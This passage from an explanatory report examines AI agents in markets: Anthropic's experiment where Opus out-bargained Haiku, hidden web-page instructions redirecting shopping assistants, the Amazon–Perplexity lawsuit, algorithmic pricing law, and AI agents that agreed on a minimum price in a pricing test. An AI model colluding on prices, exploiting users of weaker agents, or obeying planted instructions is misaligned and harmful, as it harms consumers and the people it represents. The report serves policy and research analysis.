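People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the average price was about $20. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

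People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference.

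Opus could get these prices without lying, by asking for more at the start or conceding less. Someone who sells a ruby for $35 may be happy with the deal, and only a comparison with the other market shows that it sold for $30 more there. Training agents to be honest, or punishing false claims, would therefore do little to prevent this kind of exploitation. Telling an agent to bargain harder also didn't help significantly.

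Competition between developers might not solve the problem, because people who can't tell that their agent is weak have little reason to replace it. If they can tell, they may end up in a costly race to upgrade. A better selling agent adds $2.68 to the price and a better buying agent takes off $2.45, so if both people upgraded, they would each pay for a better model and trade at almost the same price as before. The upgrade would still be worthwhile if it helped them find deals they would have missed.

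Anthropic carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, so the price gaps between the models come from markets in which no goods changed hands. This matters less because the participants didn't know which market was real. They were colleagues trading mostly cheap items, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Agents working for companies might bargain much harder against weaker opponents.

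### Influencing or excluding other people's agents

A business can also try to change what a customer's agent reads. Some ways of doing this are harmless, such as listing a product's measurements where an agent can easily find them. But a seller could hide instructions from human readers in a web page, telling any AI assistant to recommend its product. The recommendation would look like the assistant's own advice, so the customer would see no reason to complain.

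Anthropic mentions hidden instructions and competition for agents' attention as risks for future markets, and *Magentic Marketplace* showed experimentally that planted instructions can redirect weaker models' payments. These sources don't establish how often sellers plant such instructions to target real shoppers. Researchers could search shops' pages for text that people can't see, then test whether removing it changes which products assistants recommend.

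Platforms may prefer to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant in its Comet browser that logs in to users' Amazon accounts and shops for them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it wouldn't allow this, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

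Amazon says Perplexity's assistant creates privacy risks and makes shopping worse. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, as Law360 reports. Amazon also has an advertising business to protect. It told the court that it has to filter out AI visits before charging advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

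In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. An appeals court overturned this order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. The court reasoned that when the assistant shops on Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It limited the decision to the facts before it and sent the case back, so Amazon could still win.

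The developer, not the model, decided that the assistant would not identify itself. The dispute still shows that companies have a commercial reason to make their agents hard to recognise, because a platform that can identify a rival's agent can block it or show it worse offers. But anonymity also makes it harder to trace an agent that cheats.

### What competition law covers

In most countries, competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices but lets them react to each other's prices. It would be hard to ban such reactions without also banning ordinary competition, such as a shop matching a rival's discount. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm adopting pricing software on its own wouldn't break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the software then learns to collude tacitly.

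Firms can make an illegal agreement through a shared supplier without speaking to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Fisher (2025) lists US lawsuits that apply this theory to software for apartments, hotels and health insurance payments. In each, the plaintiffs say that competitors gave confidential data to one company's algorithm and accepted the prices it recommended.

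Courts have mostly let such cases proceed when the plaintiffs alleged that the software combined competitors' confidential data, according to Skadden's *Weighing the Cost* (2026). In one California case, the defendants won because the evidence showed that their algorithm didn't do this.

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the best-known example. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) says the settlement significantly restricts how RealPage can use competitors' confidential information. Because the case ended in a settlement, the court didn't decide whether the software had broken the law.

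New laws have made some cases easier to bring. Morgan Lewis lists 14 cities and counties with rules on rent algorithms, one of which takes effect in January 2027. In San Francisco, a landlord can face a penalty of up to $1,000 per apartment for each month of use. The maximum is 40 times the monthly gain per apartment that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, so even a modest chance of being caught could make the software unprofitable.

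San Francisco's rule applies to software that uses competitors' confidential data, which leaves out much of what worries researchers. German petrol stations could see each other's prices because the law required stations to publish them. Most AI sellers in pricing experiments also raised prices using only what they could observe in the market, so a similar rule for shops would not cover them.

Since January 2026, businesses may be guilty of price-fixing under California's antitrust law if they use pricing software that leads them to charge a common rate, even if they never communicate directly (McGlinchy, *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*, 2026). The law also covers public data, according to *Decoding San Diego’s New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (GlobeSt, 2025). It is unclear whether the law would apply to two shops that separately ask the same language model for prices.

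In June 2026, drivers sued Kalibrate, a British company that makes pricing software for petrol stations, and about a dozen fuel sellers, accusing them of using private data to keep Californian prices high. One of Kalibrate's tools allegedly helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at the same time. The drivers' lawyer told the Daily Journal that stations with the software charged six cents a gallon more, and up to 30 cents more where many stations used it. Kalibrate denies the claims, and no court has ruled on them, but the case may become an early legal test of such software.

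### Who answers for an agent that colludes unasked

In Anthropic's pricing test, AI agents agreed in messages on a minimum price. If two shops each told an agent to maximise profit and the agents did the same, neither owner would have asked for an agreement, and they might not know about it. A court would have to decide whether the two companies had agreed on anything.

There are good arguments for holding the owners responsible. They chose the agents, they keep the profit and they could have read the messages. If they were not responsible for agreements they didn't know about, they would have a reason to avoid checking. In the Perplexity case, the court treated the assistant as a tool of its user, and by analogy an owner might be responsible for its agent's agreements. But that decision concerned hacking, and the court warned against drawing broad rules from it.

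An agreement between language-model agents might be easier to prove than one between people, who can meet in private and write nothing down. The agents leave messages, and often notes about their plans, that a court could order a company to hand over, but this only helps if companies have to keep those records.

Tacit collusion is harder, because there is no agreement to find. Clark and Ershov discuss several ways to change the law:

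- Regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and flag programs that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high.
- Lawmakers could ban particular pricing rules that lead to collusion.
- If prices in a market turn out to be illegal, companies could have to prove that their algorithms didn't contribute. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested this.
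- The commission has also suggested considering liability for the outside experts who supply the algorithms.

Clark and Ershov argue that banning certain rules is more practical for algorithms than for people, because an algorithm's rules are written in its code. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which has no line of code that sets its response to a price cut. Fish and colleagues found that a model's behaviour also depends on the wording of its instructions. Regulators would therefore have to test the model together with the instructions a company uses, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

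### Why field data on language models are scarce

Field studies take years. The German study used data from 2016 to 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2024, and the rent data end in 2019. Language models that can trade without supervision are much newer, and Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected such agents to each other on purpose.

Even where companies do use language models to set prices, outsiders usually see only the price and can't tell whether a person, an old program or a language model chose it. The method from the German study may work less well here, because a shop that replaces one program with another might change its prices just as often as before.

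A confidential register could solve much of this problem. Companies would tell a competition authority which model sets their prices, what instructions it has and when either changes. Researchers could combine this with data on costs, prices and sales, and with any messages the agents send each other. Unlike a public label on each agent, the register wouldn't help platforms block their rivals' agents.

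An experiment would give even clearer answers, but one retailer couldn't run it alone. In Germany, margins rose only when all the competitors in a small market had adopted the software, so a retailer that gave agents to half of its shops could easily find no effect. A supplier with many competing customers could instead introduce its agent town by town, in random order, and compare prices in towns that have it with prices in towns that don't yet. Regulators would need to supervise such a trial, because real customers would pay higher prices if the agents colluded.
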